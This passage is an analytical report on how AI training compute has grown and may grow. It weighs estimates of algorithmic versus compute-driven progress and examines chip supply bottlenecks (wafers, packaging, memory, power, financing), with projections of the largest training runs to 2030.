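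These small changes make a large difference in test scores. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) finds that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. This multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79 ≈ 2.2, so a model that scored 50% would score 69%, and one that scored 90% would score 95%. Compute for the largest language models has recently grown 5× a year, which is a tenfold increase about every 17 months.

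### Does it matter which chips supply the compute?

The formula has no term for the number of chips. Training on 10,000 chips produces the same model as training on 5,000 chips that are twice as fast, apart from small rounding differences, if both run the same program on the same data. In practice there are three complications.

The compute a chip delivers depends on its memory as well as its peak speed. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links to other chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) therefore assume that H800s reach only 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training, less than Epoch AI assumes for H100s. Under these assumptions, a given number of H800s delivers less compute than the same number of H100s.

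Delay can make each FLOP less useful. A developer may need to exceed the critical batch size to keep many slow chips busy, and training then takes more FLOP to reach the same result than it would on fewer, faster chips.

A FLOP count treats 8-bit and 16-bit multiplications as equal, although 8-bit multiplication rounds more coarsely. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak at 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,513 trillion at 8 bits. Switching to 8 bits would raise a run's compute by half on paper, but the model improves as much as the formula predicts only if the coarser rounding does no harm.

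### How fast have algorithms improved?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs for the same performance. If a developer uses five times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient, its "effective compute" grows fifteenfold.

The 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on standard collections of text. They modified the loss formula to estimate how much more effective each weight and each training token became every year. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or fell by a factor of nearly 3 a year. Between 2014 and 2023, it fell by a factor of about 22,000, while the compute actually used grew about a million-fold. Multiplying these two factors gives the growth in effective compute, 58%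 of which came from compute itself, measured on a log scale.

They also calculated Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. On this measure, compute accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement in prediction, with a larger share in later years. Larger models and more data accounted for 59% of the gain between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, and 93% of the gain between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3.

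Newer models usually had both better algorithms and more compute, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically with this design. The data also contain no direct example of a 22,000-fold saving. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, reports that Parker Whitfill thinks the true rate could be up to nine times slower. Ho calls this objection potentially devastating.

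A year later, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get round the problem. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. Then they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in a generation share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. The value of b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

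e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, which leaves about 0.25 for compute, or 46% of the gain. This agrees well with the growth in training runs, since 0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27.

But the estimate of k comes from only twelve models. Estimates of the gain from algorithms are 4× to 5× a year from the first two Llama generations and 20× from the third, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. Their full range for this gain is 1× to 50×. Algorithms contribute between 0.1 and 0.5 capability units a year, so compute's share of the gain in capability could be from 9% to 82%.

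Mertens and colleagues give compute a much larger role. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, allowing for release date and developer. Across all the models, compute explains only 32% of the differences in MMLU-Pro scores. At the frontier, it accounts for 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first year, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best of the last nine months. These percentages are shares of each model's score, not of the improvement between the two models. Mertens and colleagues find that compute alone is enough to explain all of that improvement.

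Shared algorithmic progress between the first and last periods had the same effect as increasing compute 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. The paper compares this with a nearly 5,000-fold increase in the compute of the best models, which looks too high. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is only about 240 times as much as Llama 2 70B. Compute would still contribute more than shared algorithmic progress if we used the 240-fold increase, but its share of their combined contribution would fall from 81% to 73%.

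The same data also show that some developers get far more out of their compute than others. Microsoft's models performed as if they had used 60 times the compute of similar models from small developers, and DeepSeek's as if they had used 2.3 times. Some of this advantage probably comes from other models' compute. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text written by larger models, whose compute isn't counted in Phi's total. DistilBERT, an early model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute.

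### Algorithms that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers with one improvement removed at a time, such as a newer optimiser or a better way of encoding word positions, and measured how much more compute each model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, an older type of language network, to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

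The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 3.4 above the floor E, and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. This happens whenever two algorithms have different exponents. If the LSTM's loss above the floor falls as 1/C^p and the transformer's as 1/C^q, with q larger than p, then an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(q/p) to match a transformer that used C. The efficiency gain is therefore proportional to

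C^(q/p − 1)

which keeps rising with compute even if nobody invents anything else.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, their extrapolation looks like this:

| Source of the gain since the LSTM | Factor | Does it grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the transformer | 352× | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | Yes |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | No |
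| Total | about 3,400× | |

DeepMind's 2022 work led to the better balance by showing that developers should enlarge models and datasets equally. Developers who followed an earlier rule had put too much compute into model size, and the waste grew with scale. The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a log scale. From 2012 to 2023, the total comes to about 2.1× a year.

This makes it hard to separate the progress due to algorithms from the progress due to compute. The transformer appeared in 2017, but much of its benefit came later, as developers spent more on training. If a developer trains the same kind of transformer with more compute every year, its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to another transformer. Log shares divide growth cleanly when the factors multiply independently, but compute and algorithms don't. Suppose compute grows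 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.1×. Compute then accounts for 68% of the growth in effective compute, or up to 96% if every gain that depends on scale is also attributed to it. The higher figure overstates compute's share, because the extra compute would have achieved much less without the transformer.

The extrapolation is long, though. The experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, and the LSTM results cover less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the table. Researchers have also spent much less effort finding good settings for large LSTMs than for large transformers. The main result held when Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction. Ho finds the result plausible but doubts that scale explains everything, because models have recently improved a good deal without much more training compute. He thinks better data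 explains that improvement more easily.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress has been progress in data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the idea by training small models with combinations of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data helped as much as a 12× increase in compute, and better methods as much as a 3.7× increase. Together they helped only as much as an increase of about 15× (1.57× a year), not the 44× that multiplying the two gains would give.

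In Patel and Han's view, the main benefit of many of the methods was to make large training runs possible, by keeping training stable and saving memory. A small experiment doesn't show that benefit. It may also exaggerate the value of carefully chosen data, since large models can learn from a lot of mediocre text without much harm.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was close to a test of pre-training compute alone. According to the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, it used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4 and scored on or above the trend set by eight of Meta's Llama 3 models. On the scale from the Rosetta Stone paper, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. Ten times the compute should add 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39, which is about 80% of the 0.49 gain.

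Better algorithms and data should have added 0.6 units over the two years, at 0.3 units a year, but only 0.1 units of the gain remain after accounting for compute. Either OpenAI's pre-training methods improved unusually slowly or the 6× estimate is too high for this kind of model.

GPT-5 came out about half a year after GPT-4.5 and scored 2.65, although it probably used less training compute. With GPT-4.5's methods, a gain of that size would have taken

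e^(0.56 / 0.168) ≈ 28

times the compute, or between 16 and 106 times with the k of the individual Llama generations. Compute explains none of this step. For the whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compute explains at most 37%, since GPT-5 used less than ten times GPT-4's compute.

Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pre-training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, reinforcement learning and other later training raised the score from 1.77 to 2.65, a gain that would otherwise have required about 190 times the pre-training compute.

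Scaling up the training that follows pre-training was attractive because it initially took little extra compute. When this later training used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, tripling it added about 2% of the pre-training compute. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase it tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would need as much compute as pre-training after eight months. Further increases would then require large amounts of additional compute.

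Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the same training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, data and compute for experiments. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 scores slightly higher than that model on the general scale, so a single score doesn't capture everything developers care about.

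GPT-5 scored 2.65 in a setting where it reasons at length before answering, and its training total leaves out the compute this uses. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning needs about 20 times as much computation as one with 500. Part of the apparent 28-fold gain in efficiency is therefore also a shift of computation from training to use.

### Where laboratories use their chips

If all of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could work on one run at the per-chip speed of Llama 3.1's training, they would need just over three days to perform ten times as much computation as GPT-4's training used, so most of the capacity must be used for other work.

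Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on compute for research and development went to the final training runs of released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, they used the documents from the companies' stock market listings:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
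| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to running experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one model family, Hailuo, and falls to about 12% without it.

Serving users takes another large part. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and use in 2025, after giving research a higher share in 2024. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

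Spending is only a rough guide to FLOP, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning, or less in their appendix. A FLOP of reinforcement learning therefore takes roughly twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pre-training, or more, so figures for training compute understate how many chips the newer methods need.

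Having more chips for experiments probably also leads to better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that testing whether a new method works at scale often takes a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive, or even worse than the old method, in a small test. Some of the progress attributed to algorithms in the estimates may therefore come from growth in the number of chips. But DeepSeek developed influential methods with far fewer chips than the leading American companies. Ho lists how strongly algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments among the open problems.

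### From capability back to chips

If compute for training grows 5× a year and algorithms and data together improve by a factor of a, compute's share of the growth in effective compute is

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln a)

The other two shares in the table follow from earlier results, in which more chips supplied about 40% of compute growth since 2018 and denser transistors about 17%:

| Estimate of a | Per year | Compute | More chips | Denser transistors |
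|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 78% | 31% | 13% |
| Anson Ho, low end | 2× | 70% | 28% | 12% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 68% | 27% | 12% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 61% | 24% | 10% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 47% | 19% | 8% |
| Anson Ho, best guess | 10× | 41% | 16% | 7% |
| Anson Ho, high end | 50× | 29% | 12% | 5% |

Ho's 80% interval is 2× to 50×. Unlike the other estimates, his includes training after pre-training, which is one reason his best guess is higher. He adds that his best guess might change from day to day.

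Better data on chips would not narrow these ranges much. Even if we knew exactly how much of the growth in compute came from more chips, their share of the growth in capability would still vary by a factor of 2.4 across Ho's interval. The comparison between chips and transistors is much less sensitive, because changing *a* scales both shares equally. More chips contribute about 2.4 times as much as denser transistors in every row.

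The share also depends on the period. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, compute growth explains at most 37% of the capability gain, and more chips in the final training run would account for at most about 15% of the gain. The 15% estimate excludes the chips OpenAI used to run the experiments behind GPT-5 and to generate its long answers, the uses that grew fastest.

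## What could slow the growth in chip numbers?

Factory capacity is the main limit on the number of AI chips in late 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors, can't produce enough wafers for its customers, and memory and packaging are also scarce. A shortage of money could cause a bigger slowdown later, because the largest buyers' spending is growing much faster than the cash their businesses bring in. If their spending could grow only as fast as that cash, the number of chips they buy each year would hardly rise.

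### From wafer to cluster

TSMC prints processor dies on silicon wafers 30 centimetres across. Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that go around each processor. TSMC then joins the two in one package, mostly by a method called CoWoS, which places them side by side on a layer of fine wiring. Contractors build the packages into servers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists two of these contractors, Hon Hai and Wistron, among Nvidia's suppliers. Finally, the servers need space and power in a data centre.

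A shortage at any stage delays the finished chip. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes the processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before. Chips that ship in December therefore contain dies made in late summer.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists advanced wafers, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the three main bottlenecks, all in short supply since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM for their AI chips, but only about 12% of its 3 and 5 nanometre wafers. Packaging and memory probably limited production that year. Most of the wafers went into phones, PCs and other products, so AI companies could still get more wafers by outbidding other buyers.

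### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

The supply of wafers for AI can grow in two ways:

growth in AI wafers = growth in all wafers × growth in AI's share

AI's share of TSMC's 3 and 5 nanometre wafers can't exceed 100%, so raising it from 12% could in principle multiply the number of AI chips by about eight at most. Nvidia's sales grew 8.7-fold in the three years to 2025, counting each die as a chip. At that pace, AI would use all of these wafers in about three years if TSMC added no capacity.

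Most of this gain is already used up on the 3 nanometre process. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving their AI chips to it at about the same time. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nanometre output in 2026, including networking chips and the general processors in AI servers, and projects a share of 86% in 2027.

Raising AI's share of 3 nanometre wafers from 60% to 86% gives it 1.43 times as many wafers without a new factory. Going from 86% to 100% would add only a factor of 1.16. If 3 nanometre capacity grew 25% a year, AI's supply would grow about 1.8× in 2027, at most 1.45× in 2028, and 1.25× a year after that.

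The shift is also visible in TSMC's revenue. According to SemiAnalysis, smartphones fell from 46% of revenue in 2020 to 29% in 2025, while high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and ordinary processors, rose from 36% to 58%. By the third quarter of 2026, smartphones were at 21% and high-performance computing was at 68%.

TSMC could still move some wafers from phones to AI chips. Chiam and colleagues expect weaker phone sales because the memory shortage is making phones more expensive. They calculate that TSMC could make about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7, if it moved a quarter of the 437,000 three-nanometre wafers planned for phones in 2026 to AI. The Rubin figure is about two thirds of the number of chips Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025.

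This estimate may be too low. It implies about six Rubins per wafer, but a wafer has room for about 64 dies of Rubin's size, enough for 32 packages. Defects and the other chips in a Rubin server would account for part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Either way, the extra processors would also need memory and packaging.

### New factories

TSMC was slow to expand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but the company's capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52–56 billion that year. By July it had raised this to $60–64 billion, partly because its tools had become more expensive (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's October earnings call, cites analysts' forecasts of $75 billion to $90 billion for 2027.

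The company has nearly 20 factories under construction. It normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but it is making an exception for 3 nanometres:

| New 3 nanometre factory | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (second factory there) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | First half of 2028 |
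| Japan (second factory there) | 2028 |

TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) quotes two to three years to build a TSMC factory, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five years for chip factories in general. Developing a new process as well as building the factory takes five to seven years from start to high-volume production, according to TSMC. A factory approved in late 2026 is therefore unlikely to produce many chips before 2029. TSMC can get some wafers sooner by converting 5 nanometre tools to 3 nanometres, but this is another one-time gain.

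On the July call, an analyst recalled that TSMC had planned to expand its combined 3 and 5 nanometre capacity by about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, and its 2 nanometre capacity by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, replied that the figures were now higher. In October he said 2 nanometre capacity would more than double in 2027.

Suppose AI chips already use all the wafers available for them, and that supply grows between 1.25× and 1.7× a year. Nvidia's die sales grew faster than this from 2022 to 2025, by roughly 2.1× a year. If the speed of each die keeps growing as it did from the H100 to Rubin, by about 1.2× a year at 16 bits and 1.45× at 8 bits, AI computing capacity would grow between 1.5× and 2.5× a year. The top of that range is generous, since 2 nanometre production is starting from a small base and the move to shorter number formats can't continue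 for long.

A shortage of wafers limits the number of dies much more than the quality of each die, and it gives designers a strong reason to get more out of each wafer. Denser processes will help only a little. TSMC expects its next full process, A14, to arrive in 2028, three years after its 2 nanometre process, and to be nearly 20% denser.

TSMC also has reason to be cautious. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's forecast of its own demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If several cloud companies plan to win the same business, their combined orders will exceed what they eventually need. But in October he still described the gap between demand and supply as large. He couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded, according to 郑 (2026) in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

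### Packaging

Packaging capacity has grown much faster than wafer capacity. Epoch AI uses outside estimates of how many CoWoS wafers TSMC could process each month:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |

A nearly fivefold increase in two years suggests that packaging lines take less time to build than wafer factories. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues thought the packaging shortage was easing and that TSMC was deliberately matching its packaging capacity to its limited supply of wafers. But in July Wei said packaging was so tight it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's competing method, EMIB, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Companies rarely welcome a competitor, so this is fairly good evidence that the shortage was real.

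The number of packages also depends on their size. From the third quarter of 2024 to the same quarter of 2025, packaging capacity roughly doubled while the number of AI chips sold rose only 20%, probably in part because Nvidia's two-die Blackwells need much larger packages than its earlier chips.

TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the size of the largest die its machines can print in one exposure, and it is developing packages 14 times that size. By area alone, a wafer has room for about 17 of the smaller packages or six of the larger ones. Packaging therefore limits both the number of chips and how much each can contain. TSMC is also developing a method called CoPoS, which replaces round wafers with rectangular panels and should waste less space at the edges. Wei said in July that CoPoS was about a year from production.

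### Memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. By Micron's figures, HBM sales grew 1.9×, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Higher prices may account for some of the growth.

HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, according to Chiam and colleagues, and the ratio could approach four with HBM4, which the industry is introducing in 2026. Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the memory bits customers want in 2026, which at three times the area per bit is about 22% of the wafers needed.

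So AI could still take much memory from other products. Chiam and colleagues estimate that if shipments of consumer devices fell by a quarter, the freed memory would equal nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand in bits. But a wafer yields only a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary memory, so the freed wafers could raise HBM supply by about 27%. In their base case, shipments fall by 10–15%, which by the same calculation would allow about 11–16% more HBM.

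Memory makers also have less reason than before to switch from ordinary memory to HBM, because ordinary memory has become so expensive that it earns about as much as HBM sold under existing contracts, or more. AI companies would probably have to offer higher HBM prices for 2027 to change this. They also need ordinary memory. Each general-purpose processor in a Rubin rack comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as in the previous generation. Like TSMC, the memory makers can't install more machines until they build more cleanrooms.

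HBM per chip is also rising. Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia plans for 2027, will have about four times as much HBM as Rubin, but its announced peak speed is only twice as high. If the supply of HBM were fixed, switching from Rubin to Rubin Ultra would cut the number of packages to a quarter and total peak speed to half. Nvidia would presumably accept this only if buyers valued the extra memory more than the lost speed, as they may for running large models. A memory shortage therefore limits the number of chips and can also force designers to put less memory in each one.

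### Power and construction

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is faster than TSMC can build a factory.

The world's stock of AI chips grew by about 20 million H100-equivalents between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI finds that a data centre needs roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Running 20 million H100s at 700 watts each would therefore take about 28 gigawatts. B200s draw 1,000 watts but are about 2.2 times as fast, so the same capacity would take about 18 gigawatts. If new capacity keeps growing 2.5× a year and efficiency 1.3× to 1.4×, the power needed for each year's new chips will grow 1.8× to 1.9× a year.

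Power limits the number of chips more than their quality. A site with 1 gigawatt can run about 710,000 H100s or 500,000 B200s, but the B200s together provide nearly 1.6 times as much 16-bit computing capacity. An owner short of electricity will therefore usually prefer fewer, more efficient chips. Power shortages are also often local. A company that can't get a grid connection in one place can build somewhere else, and can split a training run between sites with little loss of speed. TSMC's customers have no comparable alternative for advanced wafers.

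Supplying enough power for a single training run could still become difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest runs will need 4–16 gigawatts in 2030 if power use keeps growing at its current rate.

TSMC sent staff to check construction and power supplies at data centres in the United States. In October, Wei reported that the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC benefits when investors believe this, but it would also lose a great deal of money if it built factories for chips that data centres could not install or power.

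### Money

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle own many of the largest data centres. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared their capital spending with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, spending grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

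The crossing date differs widely between companies. Oracle had already passed the crossing point and Amazon was about to. If the trends continue, Alphabet will reach it in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. Starting the cash flow trend earlier moves the date for the companies combined by about a quarter, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter.

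The growth in spending matches the growth in AI chips closely. Performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, so spending growth of 70% buys

1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5× as much new capacity each year

which is the rate that Epoch AI measures for chip sales. The match is partly luck, since capital spending also covers buildings and other equipment, and these five companies aren't the only buyers. But it gives an idea of what tighter budgets would do. If spending grew only as fast as operating cash flow, new capacity would grow

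1.23 × 1.49 ≈ 1.8× a year

The effect on the number of chips would be larger. Hardware cost per chip in leading clusters rose about 1.2× a year up to 2025. If that continued, buyers who raised their spending by 70% a year would get about 1.4 times as many chips each year. Buyers who raised it by 23% would get almost the same number as the year before, so nearly all the growth in their new capacity would have to come from better chips.

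So far outside money has filled the gap. By early June the five companies had raised $255 billion in debt and equity in 2026, more than twice their total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). They have also used large leasing arrangements, according to FactSet (2026). The companies are still profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its lifetime. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, so investors' doubts had not yet led to smaller budgets.

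Some of the spare cash is gone, though. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%. Growth at the old rate will depend increasingly on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds much faster than TSMC can build or cancel a factory.

Cost will also keep growth of 70% a year from lasting long. Investment in computing infrastructure made up 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. If that share grew 70% a year, it would reach nearly 7% in three years. Sustaining that spending would require far higher revenue from AI, or investors willing to wait unusually long for returns.

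### Which limit comes first?

Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint because the power needs of leading clusters had been doubling about every year. Chiam and colleagues agree that power and packaging were serious constraints in earlier years, but argue that by March 2026 advanced wafers had become the tightest one, followed by memory. Wei has named both wafers and packaging as constraints. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, points to spending. He says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that chipmakers would quickly feel a slowdown in spending by the biggest buyers, whether it came from funding costs or from AI companies developing new models more slowly.

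These views conflict less than they seem to because they refer to different dates. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated to 2030, while Chiam and colleagues described orders for 2026 and 2027. Epoch AI's August 2026 analysis of Anthropic's expansion also concluded only that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

For late 2026, the evidence suggests that chip factories are a tighter limit than power. If power were the tighter limit, unused chips would pile up and buyers would start to postpone orders, but TSMC's customers were asking for more. Wafers and memory are likely to stay scarce for longer than packaging because both require new cleanrooms. But relieving one shortage soon exposes another. More wafers are of little use without HBM, and Wei says that even testing machines and power-management chips, which use decades-old manufacturing processes, are in short supply.

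The order of these constraints could easily be different by 2028. Several of the new 3 nanometre factories should be running by then, and TSMC will have more than doubled its 2 nanometre capacity. Money or power would then be more likely to limit the growth in chip numbers, particularly if AI revenue disappoints.

A slowdown in the world's supply of chips may not immediately slow the growth of the largest training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data centre AI chips at any time. A company that went from the bottom of that range to the top would have four times as many chips even if the world's stock stopped growing. This is another one-time gain, and it would leave the company's competitors with fewer chips.

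### A limit or a lull?

Growth in new AI computing capacity may have slowed further since the 2023 surge ended. If so, the cause could be a shortage or, as Epoch AI acknowledges is possible, a lull between chip generations.

Packaging appears to have limited the growth in chip numbers, at least in 2025. The four largest designers were using more than 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity, and that capacity grew 1.9× in 2025, down from 2.6× in 2024. They could not have sold many more chips that year, whatever stage their new products had reached.

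The figures for 2026 fit a lull better. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing rose 20% in the second quarter and 22% in the third, a pace of about 2.1× a year. Some of that revenue came from ordinary processors, and price increases may have contributed to the growth. Wafers take about four months to become finished chips, so much of this growth would not appear in chip sales until late 2026 or early 2027. TSMC also expects total revenue in the fourth quarter to be 58% higher than a year earlier, compared with 41% in the third.

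Sales in Rubin's first full quarters should help show why growth slowed. If the slowdown was only a lull, sales should rise fast enough in 2027 to return to the earlier trend. If they stay below it while TSMC and the memory makers are still turning away orders, factory capacity is the better explanation.

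## What do the combined growth rates imply for forecasts of training compute?

If the number of chips, the length of training runs and chip performance all keep growing as they have since 2018, the largest training run of mid-2030 will use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 640 times as much as Grok 4. If only chip performance keeps improving, it will use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The hundredfold difference comes from using more chips and running them longer, which Moore's law does not predict.

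### Projecting from the separate rates

A forecast of this kind needs a starting point and a growth factor for each term of the compute identity. Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, is a reasonable start because it is the largest known run. Since 2018 the number of chips has grown 1.69× a year, training time 1.53× and per-chip performance 1.41×. Five more years of all three give

5 × 10²⁶ × (1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41)⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP

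Stopping or slowing the trends one after another gives much lower results:

| What happens after mid-2025 | Growth per year | Over five years | Largest run in mid-2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 3.65× | 640× | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Training time stops growing | 2.38× | 77× | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| Growth in chip numbers also halves | 1.83× | 21× | 1 × 10²⁸ |
| Only per-chip performance grows | 1.41× | 5.6× | 3 × 10²⁷ |

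Halving a growth rate here means halving its logarithm, so the number of chips in the third row grows by a factor of √1.69, or 1.3, each year.

The first row is hard to believe because training runs would become 8.4 times as long. A 100-day run would take more than two years, far past the economic limit of about nine months. Even with slower growth of 1.4× a year, Pilz and colleagues calculate runs of 16 months by 2030, which they also consider too long. The second row is a little too low because runs haven't reached the limit yet. On Epoch AI's trend, they would reach it in May 2027, at about 1.9 times their mid-2025 length. Including that one-time gain raises the second result to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

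Combined, the separate rates give growth of 3.65× a year, compared with the 4.17× that Epoch AI measured directly. After five years, the direct rate leads to 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about twice what the separate rates give. Epoch AI's 10th and 90th percentiles for the direct rate, 3.74× and 4.62×, lead to 4 × 10²⁹ and 1 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The direct rate is the better choice if every trend continues, but it can't show what happens when one stops. A forecaster needs the separate rates to work that out, and should expect the five-year result to be too low by about a factor of two.

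The choice of which models to sample matters even more. Training compute for the five largest language models has grown 5× a year, and longer training runs account for a factor of 1.4 of that growth. At this rate, a projection from Grok 4 reaches 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2030. If training time stops growing, compute grows 3.6× a year and reaches 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the same as the first row of the table. Switching from one of Epoch AI's samples to another therefore changes the forecast about fivefold, roughly as much as it would change if training time stopped growing.

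The scenarios also treat the factors as independent, but they aren't. Epoch AI points out that when runs can't get longer, developers can build clusters faster or spread each run over more clusters. To keep compute growing 3.65× a year, they would have to increase the number of chips by 1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 2.6× a year. Starting from 200,000 chips, as many as Colossus had in early 2025, they would need 23 million by mid-2030. At the old rate of 1.69× a year, they would have 2.8 million.

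### Earlier forecasts that cost would end the trend

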